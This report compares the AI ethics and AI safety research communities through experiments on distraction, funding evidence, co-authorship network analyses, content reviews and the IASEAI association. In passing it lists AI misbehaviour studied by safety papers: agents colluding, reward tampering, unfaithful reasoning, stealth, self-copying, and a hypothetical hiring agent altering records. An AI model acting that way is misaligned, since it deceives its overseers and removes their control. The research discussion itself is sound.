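Existential risk is more prominent in policy. Three of the four roundtables on risk at Britain's 2023 summit dealt with subjects related to it. In *Mapping the individual, social, and biospheric impacts of Foundation Models* (2024), Domínguez Hernández and colleagues describe a "visibility gap" between the harms researchers have documented and the mainly hypothetical ones that influential international initiatives discuss. Work on existential risk is also well funded. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) cites a 2024 report that the Future of Life Institute had received more than $600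 million.

Critics add that AI companies benefit from frightening predictions about AI. Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas (2024), in *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural*, explain that such predictions make a product seem powerful, attract investors and recruits, and give executives a larger role in policy debates. This can happen whether or not the predictions are true.

Swoboda and colleagues answer that ChatGPT is a simpler explanation for the surge in investment. They also point out that executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, usually by playing risks down, as tobacco companies did. This is a fair point about industry in general, but an AI company can both emphasize risks and play them down. Sam Altman proposed a licensing agency to the Senate while OpenAI was lobbying the EU against treating its models as inherently high-risk.

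**Do present harms lose?** This premise matters most, and it is the only one that researchers have tested with experiments.

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

*Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms* (Hoes and Gilardi, 2025) reports three experiments conducted in 2024. One group of participants read five news headlines, each with a short opening text, about existential threats from AI. A second group read five about immediate harms such as bias and misinformation, and a third read five about the benefits of AI. A control group saw no headlines. The researchers used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times* so that the quality of the writing would not differ between topics.

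The three studies had 10,800 participants: 3,000 Americans in the first, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in the second, and 4,800 Americans in the third. Participants rated whether AI was capable of causing various harms, how likely those harms were within ten years, and how great the impact would be. Hoes and Gilardi registered their hypotheses in advance, so they could not choose them to fit the results.

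The table shows the effect of reading headlines about existential threats. The P value is the probability of an effect at least that large if the headlines made no difference. The researchers adjusted it because they tested many hypotheses. By convention, a P value below 0.05 counts as statistically significant.

| What participants rated | Scale | Earlier study | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm | 1 to 5 | +0.28 (P under 0.01) | +0.25 (P = 0.01) |
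| AI's capability to cause immediate harm | 1 to 5 | +0.18 (P under 0.01) | +0.12 (P = 0.22) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | +0.36 (P = 0.37) | +0.07 (P = 0.71) |
| Impact of immediate harm | 1 to 10 | −0.42 (P = 0.051) | +0.11 (P = 0.67) |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm but did not consistently reduce worry about immediate harm, and in the first study they increased it. In the second study, people who had read about existential threats thought immediate harms would have less impact, which would suggest distraction, but the effect narrowly missed statistical significance. It did not recur in the third study, which was larger and had each person rate every statement instead of one chosen at random.

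Participants in every group of the third study also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so. Among campaigners, Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025) similarly argue that warnings of extinction have not produced sustained public action, and that people worry more about threats to their jobs, relationships and mental health.

This is good evidence against the idea that an alarming headline distracts readers from bias, but much weaker evidence about institutions. A participant can give every risk a high score, whereas a foundation that funds one project has less money for the next. The participants were also members of the public who had just read five headlines, not officials who had spent years hearing from lobbyists. *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models* (2026) likewise concludes that the experiments do not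 settle what happens to funding, expertise and the attention of regulators. Hoes claimed only, in the University of Zurich's announcement, that discussion of long-term risks does not "automatically" come at the expense of present ones.

### Evidence about money and laws

Swoboda and colleagues partly rely on an analysis posted on the Effective Altruism Forum in late 2023, which looked at institutions more directly. Its author worked in AI governance, closer to the safety side, and called each piece of evidence weak on its own.

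After the pause letter, Google searches for AI ethics organisations mostly held steady or rose. One analysis used a statistical model to separate the effect of interest in existential risk from that of interest in AI generally. Most of the effects were too small to distinguish from zero. Interest in existential risk seemed to reduce searches about copyright but increase searches for the Algorithmic Justice League, Joy Buolamwini's campaign group, by about the same amount.

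Grants also continued. In 2021 the Ford Foundation gave the Algorithmic Justice League $570,000 over five years, or $114,000 a year. In August 2023 it gave $1.33 million over three years, or about $443,000 a year. Ten American foundations then promised more than $200 million for work on current harms.

President Biden's executive order of October 2023 dealt with bias, fraud, privacy and job losses. In 2024 California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed several bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the bill most focused on catastrophe. A second post on the same forum suggests that the pause letter may even have helped the EU's AI Act. A group of European Parliament members wrote their own version of the letter, although they doubted the original's claims about extinction.

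None of this shows what would have happened without the talk of existential risk. Interest in all kinds of AI harm grew after ChatGPT, so grants for AI ethics could have risen even if that talk drew some money away from them. But a donor who gives money to prevent extinction might never have given it to fight bias.

The British institute's decision to drop bias and the shorter list of compulsory risks in the EU's code of practice, both discussed in earlier sections, seem to support the critics. But the British government cited national security as the reason for its decision. A better test would track a fixed resource, such as one foundation's AI budget or one committee's hearing time, to see which subjects lost money or time when existential risk gained it.

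**Do the remedies differ?** Gebru and colleagues' demands overlap with the letter's more than the tone of their statement suggests.

| Proposal | Pause letter | Gebru and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Marking synthetic media | Yes | Yes |
| Developers answer for harm | Yes, through legal liability | Yes, for what their products generate |
| Public disclosure of training data | Not requested | Yes |
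| A say for the people most affected | Not requested | Yes |
| Tracking large computing resources | Yes | Not requested |
| Public money for technical safety research | Yes | Not requested |
| Six-month pause | Yes | Not requested |

Rules on liability or labelling could serve both sides, but other measures compete. Swoboda and colleagues concede that removing bias from training data may be a priority for reducing present harms but do little about existential risk. Some proposals may also work against each other. Someone who fears a race to build superintelligence may want only a few closely supervised companies to develop AI, which would create the concentration of power that Gebru and colleagues criticise.

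Overall, the evidence is against the claim that concern about extinction makes people care less about bias. It does not rule out that particular institutions have given bias less attention in order to focus on extinction.

### The charges against AI ethics

People in AI safety complain in turn that recommendations from AI ethics are often too loose to act on. Some people in AI ethics agree, at least about company principles. Peter Asaro, writing in Public Seminar, describes these principles as abstract, unenforced and of little help in designing software. Google, for example, had a principle against building weapons, but its chief executive would not say whether analysing video from military drones broke it.

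For example, an instruction to make the résumé screener in the first section fair does not specify which measure of fairness to use. A limit on training computation is far easier to check.

One reply is that this criticism applies to principles, not to the whole field. Whether a company has disclosed its training data, for example, is a matter of fact. Gender Shades measured error rates so clearly that companies had to respond. Some choices also need to stay open until the setting is known, because a fair way to select job applicants may be a poor way to select patients for surgery.

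AI safety has vague language too. The pause letter called for systems that are "safe beyond a reasonable doubt", but no test for that existed. Bristow and colleagues make a similar point about "alignment", a word that does not specify whether a system should follow people's stated wishes, their behaviour or their interests, or whose wishes count when people disagree.

The more serious charge is that AI ethics neglects severe risks. Bristow and colleagues report that safety researchers think their critics dismiss the risk of uncontrollable AI without good arguments and use insults such as "spicy autocorrect". If the danger is real, working only on bias would be futile because it would not prevent the disaster.

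There is a case for taking the danger seriously even if it is unlikely. If the chance that AI kills everyone is only 0.1%, the expected loss is 8 million of the roughly 8 billion people alive, before counting future generations. Many experts would put the chance higher. Hoes and Gilardi cite a survey in which machine learning researchers gave a median estimate of 5% for outcomes such as human extinction.

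Critics answer that nobody knows how to estimate such a number. If the 0.1% is a guess, so are the 8 million lives, and anyone can make a cause look urgent by imagining large enough stakes. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) argues that none of the developments that would have to precede a catastrophe had happened, while job losses, bias and concentrated computing power were already visible. But its data stop in 2025, and AI systems have become much more capable since.

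*Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* is a stronger reply because it addresses the safety community's reasoning directly, which at least answers the complaint that sceptics offer only insults. It disputes recent versions of the argument that advanced systems would seek power as a means to almost any goal. It also holds that a concern with this much money and political support behind it needs an equally strong argument.

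Another reply is that, although AI could be extremely dangerous, no one needs to study superintelligence to prevent the harm. On this view the danger comes from human failings such as recklessness, greed and poor regulation, which there are good reasons to correct anyway. If the maker of the hiring agent had to keep logs and answer for what its product does, those duties would help against both discrimination and tampering.

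Swoboda and colleagues accept much of this but argue that someone still has to study the extreme cases to find out which failings matter most, and that careful people working separately could create a danger that none of them intended. Ordinary accountability rules, for example, would probably not have produced the British institute's tests, because an employer that checks its screener for bias has no reason to find out whether the underlying model can copy itself.

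### Where the two camps misdescribe people

Bristow and colleagues describe the quarrel as one between two stereotypes, Ethics and Alignment. The stereotypical Ethics camp cares about social harm, thinks its causes are social and regards recent progress in AI as hype. The stereotypical Alignment camp cares about human extinction, treats it as a technical problem and gets its philosophy from effective altruism.

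These descriptions are partly true. Bristow and colleagues think the deepest difference is over how likely people are to lose control of AI. Someone who considers that nearly impossible will see money spent on preventing it as waste, and may doubt the motives of anyone who asks for more. They also find a difference in values. Safety researchers tend to count everyone's interests equally, including those of future people, whereas ethics researchers give priority to those who are already worst off.

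But the stereotypes combine several opinions that people can hold separately. Someone may believe that AI is advancing quickly and still care most about surveillance, or may fear losing control of AI and despise the companies that warn about it. Vardi and Winfield signed a letter from a safety organisation for reasons that fit neither stereotype. The usual labels are also misleading, because discrimination will not end in the near term, and a biased system that police use is a safety problem for the people it wrongly identifies.

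The division into two camps also leaves out many others, including security specialists, open-source developers, and people outside rich countries. The largest omission may be people who want AI to advance faster. *The Stories We Govern By* (Oldenburg and Papyshev, 2025) compares three positions, using one text for each: the Machine Intelligence Research Institute on extinction, the investor Marc Andreessen on acceleration, and Gebru's research institute, DAIR, on present harms. Andreessen treats regulation itself as the danger. The other two have a good deal in common by comparison, since both would let society refuse to build a technology. Three texts can't represent three movements, but comparing them shows how much the choice of camps affects who looks like an opponent.

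Bristow and colleagues suggest several ways to reduce the hostility. Governments could give different concerns to different teams, so that the concerns do not compete for attention. Researchers could test disputed claims, as Hoes and Gilardi did. People could also say publicly when they agree with the other side. The severity of the hostility is hard to judge from their paper alone, because they withheld some references to protect the individuals involved.

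### Agreeing on a policy for different reasons

In 2021, before the letter made their dispute widely known, Stix and Maas proposed a way for the two sides to cooperate. They borrowed the idea of an "incompletely theorised agreement" from constitutional law, in which people settle a practical question without resolving their deeper disagreement. This suits cases where the question is urgent and the disagreement is unlikely to end soon. One of their examples is the Universal Declaration of Human Rights, in which countries agreed on a list of rights without agreeing on why people have them.

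They also give three examples from the history of technology. In 2003 a public dispute between the nanotechnology researchers Eric Drexler and Richard Smalley left people with a crude picture of the field, and researchers missed a chance to work together on responsible development. Biologists did better in 1975, when they met at Asilomar in California and set shared standards for research on recombinant DNA (genetic material combined from different organisms). In the 1950s and 1960s, scientists who opposed defences against ballistic missiles agreed on concrete goals and built links with American officials and Soviet colleagues, which helped lead to the 1972 treaty limiting such defences.

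Stix and Maas chose these cases to illustrate their point, so the cases are not a test of it. The treaty also depended on two governments that had their own reasons to sign. The biologists at Asilomar shared a profession and a set of techniques, whereas ethics and safety researchers mostly do not.

Stix and Maas suggest cooperation on military uses of AI, disinformation, manipulation, and rules for publishing research that others could misuse. Two people could vote for the same law limiting AI-generated disinformation, one because the disinformation targets minorities and the other because a confused society would handle a later crisis badly.

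The main objection is that such an agreement can hide a real conflict. Stix and Maas warn that an agreement may break down when circumstances change, or cut short a debate that would have led both sides to a better policy. They think the worst outcome is agreement on a phrase such as "responsible AI development", which conceals the dispute and changes nothing. They therefore want people to agree on specific measures, such as a certification scheme with named tests.

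Even a specific measure, such as the rule that a person must approve each of the hiring agent's decisions, can fail to resolve the conflict. A recruiter with four hours to review 200 decisions has 72 seconds for each. In that time, the recruiter could read an applicant's objections or check whether the agent has altered any records, but probably not both.

The Future of Life Institute and the signatories of the AI Now statement both got the EU's AI Act to cover general-purpose models, without settling whose reasons were better. The question came back when experts wrote the code of practice. They kept loss of control on the compulsory list of risks but removed discrimination.

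## How far the research communities overlap

Most people in AI ethics and AI safety publish papers but never write or reply to an open letter. Papers also record who worked with whom and on what, so they are a better guide to how separate the two communities are than the dispute over the pause letter. Two research teams have analysed these papers on a large scale, and a third asked the researchers directly.

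### Who writes papers with whom

For *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research*, released in December 2025, Roytburg and Miller collected 102,329 papers published at twelve conference series between 2020 and 2025. Four of the series cover AI and machine learning in general, and five cover language processing. The other three are FAccT, AIES and a conference on secure and trustworthy machine learning.

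To find relevant papers, Roytburg and Miller drew up 114 safety keywords and 102 ethics keywords from surveys of each field. In a test on 225 papers, the safety keywords matched 41% of the irrelevant papers, and the ethics keywords 56%. They therefore had a language model read the title and abstract of each matching paper and discard those that were mainly about something else. Two people checked 120 of the model's decisions and agreed with 91% and 94% of them. This left 6,442 papers by 20,690 authors.

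Each paper's score is the share of its matched keywords that are safety keywords, so a paper with three safety keywords and one ethics keyword scores 0.75. A paper that scores 1 is "pure" safety, one that scores 0 is pure ethics, and anything in between is "mixed". About 45% of the papers were pure safety, 46% pure ethics and 9.5% mixed. Authors were scored in the same way, from all their papers together.

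Roytburg and Miller also drew a network of the 4,564 authors who had at least two papers in the collection, linking any two who had written a paper together. They found that 83.1% of the links joined authors from the same community.

### Homophily among six authors

Homophily is the share of links in a network that join members of the same group. Suppose Ana, Ben and Chloe write mostly about safety, and Dev, Ella and Farid write mostly about ethics. Each pair of safety authors has written a paper together, which makes three links. Ella has written one paper with Dev and another with Farid, which makes two more. Chloe and Dev have also written a paper together, which makes a sixth. Five of the six links join members of the same group, so homophily is 5/6, or 83%, almost the same as in the real network.

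The figure for each group is lower than the overall figure. Four links involve a safety author, and three of them stay within safety (75%). Three links involve an ethics author, and two of them stay within ethics (67%). Both figures are lower because the link between Chloe and Dev, which connects the two groups, is counted only once overall but is included in each group's figure.

Even people who chose their co-authors at random would produce some homophily. Six people form 15 possible pairs, 6 of which are within a group, so random links would give 40% on average. With two large groups of equal size, the figure would be about 50%, which is the appropriate baseline for the 83.1%.

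Suppose Chloe and Dev's joint paper matches both kinds of keywords. Both then have a mixed record, and the result depends on how the analyst treats them.

| Treatment of Chloe and Dev | Links counted | Links within a group | Homophily |
|---|---|---|---|
| Assign each to the side they mostly write about | 6 | 5 | 83% |
| Make them a third group | 6 | 3 | 50% |
| Leave them out | 2 | 2 | 100% |

This matters a lot for the real network, because 51% of its authors had a mixed record, while 27% were pure safety authors and 22% were pure ethics authors.

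### What the 83.1% can mean

Roytburg and Miller do not explain how they counted the links of mixed authors, but their other figures imply that the count must have had only two groups. They report homophily of 73.5% for safety authors and 68.2% for ethics authors. For every 100 links between the two groups, those percentages imply about 277 links within safety and 214 within ethics. That makes 491 of 591 links within a group, or 83.1%, exactly the figure they report.

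They also cannot have left out everyone with a mixed record. Under their scoring rule, a pure safety author has no paper that matches an ethics keyword, and a pure ethics author has no paper that matches a safety keyword. The two could never have written a paper together, because it would have to match a keyword of one kind or the other, and one of them would then no longer count as pure. Homophily among pure authors would therefore be 100% by definition. They must have assigned some mixed authors to a side, probably the one that most of their keywords favoured.

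The 83.1% figure most likely means that about five in six links join people whose papers lean toward the same field. Roytburg and Miller describe it as the share of collaborations between authors "exclusively focused" on one field, which is a much stronger claim and doesn't fit their data.

The figure is probably also a little too high, because a joint paper both links its authors and makes their records more alike. If Ana and Ben have two papers each and wrote one of them together, half of each person's record is the same paper. They would tend to get the same label even if neither cared which field the other worked in. Roytburg and Miller checked their result by shuffling the labels among authors at random, and the real homophily was clearly higher. But shuffling also breaks the connection between a joint paper and its authors' labels, so it can't correct for the effect of shared papers.

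The same figure for another pair of subjects would make this one easier to interpret. People who work on machine translation probably also write most of their papers with each other, so doing so isn't necessarily a sign of a schism.

Another problem is that the keywords identify subjects more than communities. "Testing" and "validation" are on the safety list and "bias detection" is on the ethics list, so a paper about testing a bias detector counts as mixed even if its authors have never thought about losing control of AI. Some of the 51% may have mixed records for reasons like this, so those records don't prove that half of all researchers move freely between the communities either.

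Only 1,349 of the 6,442 papers came from FAccT and AIES, so at least 1,610 of the 2,959 pure ethics papers came from other conferences. An author at one of those may work on hate speech detection without knowing anyone at FAccT. Roytburg and Miller also left out preprints and forum posts, where much of the safety community, in Bowman's narrow sense, publishes. They note that co-authorship doesn't measure whether people read or influence each other.

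### The 5% who connect the fields

According to the abstract of *Mind the Gap!*, 5% of papers account for more than 85% of the connections between safety and ethics, but the results behind this claim are about authors. Roytburg and Miller looked for the shortest chain of co-authors linking each safety author to each ethics author. The best-connected 5% of authors, about 228 people, were on 88.1% of those chains, and the top 1% were on 58.0%.

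Nearly all of this concentration arises because a few people with many co-authors connect everybody to everybody, whatever their subject, so it is little evidence that a few go-betweens hold the two fields together. When Roytburg and Miller kept the network as it was and shuffled the labels, the top 5% were still on 86.4% of the chains. The real figure is only slightly higher, though the difference is statistically significant.

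They also call the connection fragile, because the share of chains running through the top 1% fell to zero once they removed the 100 best-connected authors. It fell to zero in the shuffled networks as well.

Distances between authors are better evidence of a gap. Roytburg and Miller counted how many pairs of authors were within five steps of each other, where a co-author is one step away and a co-author's co-author is two.

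| Pair of authors | Connected within 5 steps | Connected within 7 steps |
|---|---|---|
| Two safety authors | 23.6% | 40.0% |
| Two ethics authors | 15.0% | 29.5% |
| One of each | 16.9% | 33.8% |

Within five steps, 16.9% of the safety–ethics pairs were connected, compared with the 21.5% expected with random labels, which shows some separation. By seven steps, the difference between cross-field and within-field pairs was no longer statistically significant. An ethics author was slightly more likely to be within five steps of a safety author than of another ethics author. If a community is a group of people who work together, ethics in this network looks more like several small communities than one.

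### What the two literatures are about

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh compared the content of papers, because researchers can study the same problem without ever meeting. They published the study in March 2026 and have since enlarged it to cover the 1,775 ethics papers and 1,780 safety papers described in the first section. The safety papers include the 383 from their earlier review, *AI Safety for Everyone*.

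They listed 60 specific risks and 79 remedies that ethics papers discuss, and 56 risks and 70 remedies that safety papers discuss. One of the two then read every title and abstract and assigned each paper up to three categories, once from its own field's list and once from both lists combined. With the combined lists, a safety paper could be assigned a risk from the ethics list.

Some risks appeared almost entirely in one collection. Only ethics papers paid much attention to the following:

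- software that manages people at work
- the unequal effects of AI on the climate and environment
- companies collecting data without consent
- the difference between how fair a system is and how fair people think it is

Safety papers had their own specialities:

- outsiders tampering with an agent's reward signal
- agents colluding with each other
- systems that improve themselves repeatedly
- models that write out reasoning that doesn't match how they reached an answer

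The remedies divided in a similar way. Ethics papers proposed more openness from institutions, for example, while safety papers covered "machine unlearning" (removing something a trained model has learned) and monitoring of a model's written reasoning.

The collections also shared seven kinds of risk. The table lists six. The seventh is that developers may misstate what a system needs to do because they don't understand how it works.

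| Shared concern | What ethics papers ask | What safety papers ask |
|---|---|---|
| Explanation | Can the person affected understand the decision and act on it? | Can researchers understand, monitor and control the model? |
| Benchmarks | Do the tests reveal unfair results? | Do the tests reveal weak performance, misuse or dangerous abilities? |
| Governance gaps | Who is liable? | Will the system stay reliable throughout its life? |
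| Data transparency | Where did the data come from, and is any of it copyrighted or abusive? | How do the data affect what the model can do and what it memorises? |
| Misuse | Can people use the system for impersonation or give it immoral orders? | Can people break its safeguards or poison its training data? |
| Changing data | Does the system stay fair? | Does the system stay accurate? |

Several of these pairs of questions can be answered with much the same evidence. Suppose an employer trains the résumé screener on applicants in one country and then uses it in another. A safety researcher would measure how much accuracy falls, and an ethics researcher would measure whether the gap between men and women widens. Both tests use the same new applications, so one team could easily run both. The two questions about explanation have less in common. A diagram of a model's internal computation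 could be useful to the model's developer but no help to a rejected applicant.

### Are safety papers becoming more like ethics papers?

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh also measured whether the two literatures were converging. They used a language model to turn each title and abstract into a long list of numbers, so that texts with similar meanings get similar lists. The average similarity between the lists for ethics papers and those for safety papers rose over the years. Most of this change came from safety papers becoming more similar to the average ethics paper.

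This fits some of what has happened in safety research. Work on jailbreaking, persuasion and harmful answers deals with products that millions of people use, as ethics research always has. But Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh mention a more mundane explanation, that researchers increasingly use AI tools to write, which makes their prose more alike. Both fields may also simply have switched to studying large language models. A paper on gender bias in chatbots and a paper on deception in chatbots would share many words even if neither drew on the other's field.

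### The limits of the comparison

Abstracts leave out a great deal. A safety paper may discuss discrimination for two pages without mentioning it in its abstract, or it may mention "responsible AI" only in its abstract. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh put the papers and categories in random order to reduce bias, but only one annotator decided what each paper was about, so it is unknown how often another reader would have disagreed.

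The ethics collection consists of papers from chosen venues, while most of the safety collection consists of papers by chosen authors, so a paper about superintelligence published at AIES counts as ethics. These different selection rules would probably make the collections differ somewhat even if the fields were identical. Both collections also omit law reviews, philosophy journals and the forums where safety researchers argue most freely.

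### Four ways of dealing with the other side

Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh describe four "modes of engagement", which depend on whether a paper deals directly with the tension between ethics and safety and on whether it combines ideas from both.

Disengagement means neither including both sets of concerns nor addressing the tension between them. In radical confrontation, people address the tension, but mainly to discredit the other side. In compartmentalised coexistence, they include both sets of concerns but avoid the hard questions. For example, one team at a conference handles fairness, another handles alignment, and nobody asks how the two affect each other. Critical bridging means discussing the disagreements openly and looking for problems that both sides could work on. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh favour bridging, though they think well-researched confrontation can be useful because it exposes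 assumptions that people would otherwise be too polite to question.

They had a language model sort the papers into the four modes. The counts for each field below follow from the totals they report.

| Mode | Ethics papers | Safety papers | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Disengagement | 1,704 | 1,688 | 3,392 (95.4%) |
| Compartmentalised coexistence | 24 | 48 | 72 (2.0%) |
| Critical bridging | 21 | 38 | 59 (1.7%) |
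| Radical confrontation | 26 | 6 | 32 (0.9%) |

A person independently checked 272 of these papers. Agreement with the model was 0.68 for the first question and 0.62 for the second, where 0 is no better than chance and 1 is perfect. That is reasonable for judgements of this kind, but only 163 papers fall outside the largest category, so a few dozen mistakes could change the smaller counts substantially.

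Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh define "disengagement" as a refusal to engage or a withdrawal, which is probably too harsh a description of most of the 3,392 papers. A researcher writing about mislabelled training images, for example, has no particular reason to mention the quarrel. The figure is better evidence that the quarrel rarely comes up in research than that researchers are avoiding it.

Of the 32 confrontational papers, 26 are ethics papers. This may be because the distraction argument gives ethics researchers a reason to write about safety, while safety researchers who find ethics too vague can ignore it. It may also be because the collection excludes blog posts, where safety researchers can attack AI ethics.

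Even the papers that engaged with the other field seldom contradicted it. A language model identified 1,254 places where the 163 papers discussed a particular risk or remedy. The papers endorsed the idea in 71% of these places, qualified it in 26%, and rejected it in about 1%.

In about three-quarters of the 163 papers, across both fields, researchers questioned what tests of AI systems can prove. Ethics researchers complained that many benchmarks lack a definition of what they measure. Safety researchers found that a tool meant to detect whether a model believes a statement might only detect the word "not". Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh think the largest opportunity for cooperation is a joint account of what evaluations can establish.

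They also want people to study how one field's remedies affect the other's. For example, one paper reports that methods for making language models less toxic can bias them against marginalised groups. A safety team could therefore cause discrimination while reducing harmful output, and researchers in neither field would notice if they ran only their own tests.

Only six of the safety and ethics papers that engaged with the other field discussed whether AI systems that are safe individually might be dangerous together. Public oversight, including independent audits and incident reports, appeared in 13 of the 38 safety papers that tried to bridge the fields but in only 1 of the 21 ethics papers. The low figure for ethics papers is surprising, given how much ethics researchers care about accountability.

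### Where governance went

Neither study treats governance as a third group. Roytburg and Miller put "AI governance" and "AI regulation" on their list of ethics keywords. Gyevnár and Kasirzadeh classified papers from the Centre for the Governance of AI, which began inside Bostrom's Future of Humanity Institute, as safety papers. They did the same with papers from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative and the RAND research organisation.

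A paper from the Centre for the Governance of AI on licensing advanced models could thus be classed as an ethics paper in one study and a safety paper in the other. This also weakens the finding that researchers in both fields worry about governance gaps, because some of the safety papers on governance came from governance specialists. The overlap may therefore be partly between ethics and governance rather than ethics and safety.

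Both studies omit governance specialists who don't publish at academic conferences, including most of the regulators, auditors and standards writers discussed in earlier sections. Neither study shows whether those people work more closely with ethics researchers, with safety researchers or with each other.

### What researchers say about each other

Bo and colleagues treated governance as a separate group in their August 2026 study. Their 93 respondents were 32 technical, 26 sociotechnical (studying technology together with the people around it), 25 governance and 10 normative researchers. They also interviewed 17 people. They mainly studied why research on AI harm so rarely involves studying human beings, but they also asked about collaboration.

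Of the 93 respondents, 77 (83%) identified with more than one area. This percentage is close to Roytburg and Miller's homophily figure only by coincidence. The two findings are compatible, because people can have broad interests and still write papers with a narrow set of colleagues.

Technical researchers collaborated across disciplines significantly less than sociotechnical and governance researchers did. They also saw less advantage than sociotechnical researchers did in studying people rather than using methods such as automated benchmarks.

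Respondents agreed more about the risks themselves. Bo and colleagues asked them to rate four scenarios, including biased decisions and human extinction. The technical, sociotechnical and governance groups gave similar ratings of how serious each scenario was. The one clear difference was that governance researchers expected the harms sooner. The similarity between the technical and sociotechnical ratings suggests that disagreement about what is dangerous is not the main reason the communities are separate.

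The interviews suggest more practical reasons for the separation, which can apply whatever a researcher thinks about longtermism. One researcher estimated that a paper based only on computation costs less than $1,000, while another lost the grant for a planned $300,000 experiment with human participants. A doctoral student with sociotechnical interests, whose supervisor wanted better benchmark scores, planned to "shoehorn in" the important questions while making the thesis look like ordinary AI research. A theoretical researcher avoided studies of people for fear that colleagues would dismiss them as "woman" research.

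The sample probably understates the hostility between the fields. Bo and colleagues recruited mainly from people who had attended a conference intended to bring safety and ethics together, and people who despise the other community would be unlikely to attend.

### The International Association for Safe and Ethical AI

The conference belongs to the International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI). The association grew out of Britain's AI safety summit in November 2023, according to the CDAC Network, a humanitarian group affiliated with the association. A steering committee led by the computer scientist Stuart Russell met in May 2024. The association became a legal non-profit in November 2024 and now has more than 2,000 members.

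Russell, its president, comes from the safety community, but the governing council is more mixed. One of its committees includes Francesca Rossi of IBM, Gaia Marcus of the Ada Lovelace Institute, and Margaret Mitchell, who co-wrote the "Stochastic Parrots" reply to the pause letter. Oxford's Institute for Ethics in AI is an affiliate.

Much of the association's money comes from the Future of Life Institute, which published the pause letter. The institute's *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2025) records a grant of $1.85 million for general support, and its *International Association for Safe and Ethical AI (IASEAI)* (2026) records another of $1.95 million. Mitchell, one of the letter's critics, now helps guide an association that the institute funds. That is either a good sign for cooperation or a reason to watch how the association sets its priorities, although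 general support leaves it free to decide how to spend the money.

The first conference took place in Paris in February 2025. SRI's *The path to safe, ethical AI*, a report from a University of Toronto institute, lists Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio among the attendees. The association ended the conference with a ten-point call to action for binding safety standards and more public research funding. More than 800 researchers from 65 countries attended the second conference in February 2026, according to Forbes' *As Davos & India Celebrated AI, Paris Sounded The Alarm*.

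Besides policy papers, the association publishes its conference proceedings. The volume that IASEAI released in July 2026 has 58 items, including Roytburg and Miller's study. Many of them would have suited a more specialised venue. "Evaluating Frontier Models for Stealth and Situational Awareness" is safety research, and its authors include Allan Dafoe, the first director of the Centre for the Governance of AI. "AI Greenwashing?", on companies' environmental policies, would suit FAccT. The volume also includes a proposed international agreement to prevent the premature creation of superintelligence, and a paper on legal protection under the EU AI Act. Publishing these together makes it easier for readers to come across work from the other field, but on its own it is closer to compartmentalised coexistence than to bridging.

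Some of the work spans more than one community. One paper examines uncertainty and fairness together in recommender systems. Another concerns interpretability in mental health support, where the person who needs the explanation may be a patient. *IASEAI‘2026 Conference*, from the German AI research centre DFKI, describes GRACE, a system that controls what an AI agent may do. One part applies moral rules, which it learns from the feedback of a human "moral instructor". A second part lets the agent choose the most effective action that the rules allow, and a third checks that the agent obeys them.

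The rules for the hiring agent might forbid it to alter personnel records or to reject anyone without a reason. Safety researchers would recognise the method, since it restricts what an agent can do. Ethics researchers would ask who the moral instructor is. If it is the employer, the rules will reflect what the employer thinks is fair, and applicants will have no say.

DFKI's researchers also organised a workshop on human oversight with colleagues from Freiburg and Oxford. They discussed what makes oversight effective and how it differs from merely having a person in the process. Human oversight is a good subject for joint work. A recruiter with two hundred decisions to approve, for example, may not be able to check each one properly.

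Still, Roytburg and Miller point out in the published version of *Mind the Gap! Pathways Towards Unifying AI Safety and Ethics Research* that the association's call for papers tends to put safety and ethics in separate tracks. Some of the people Bo and colleagues interviewed liked the idea of the 2026 conference but thought that safety dominated it. One said that "the safety groups have money and presence", and another said the attempts at bridging "didn't quite work this year".

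Roytburg and Miller want the association to hold joint tracks, use review panels with members from both fields, and run some events where technical researchers and social scientists have to write papers together. This would certainly create more links between the fields, but it is less certain to improve the research. Bo and colleagues warn of "human-washing", in which researchers add a token study of people to make their work look sound. A co-authorship rule could go wrong in the same way if a safety team finishes a paper and then looks for an ethicist to sign it.
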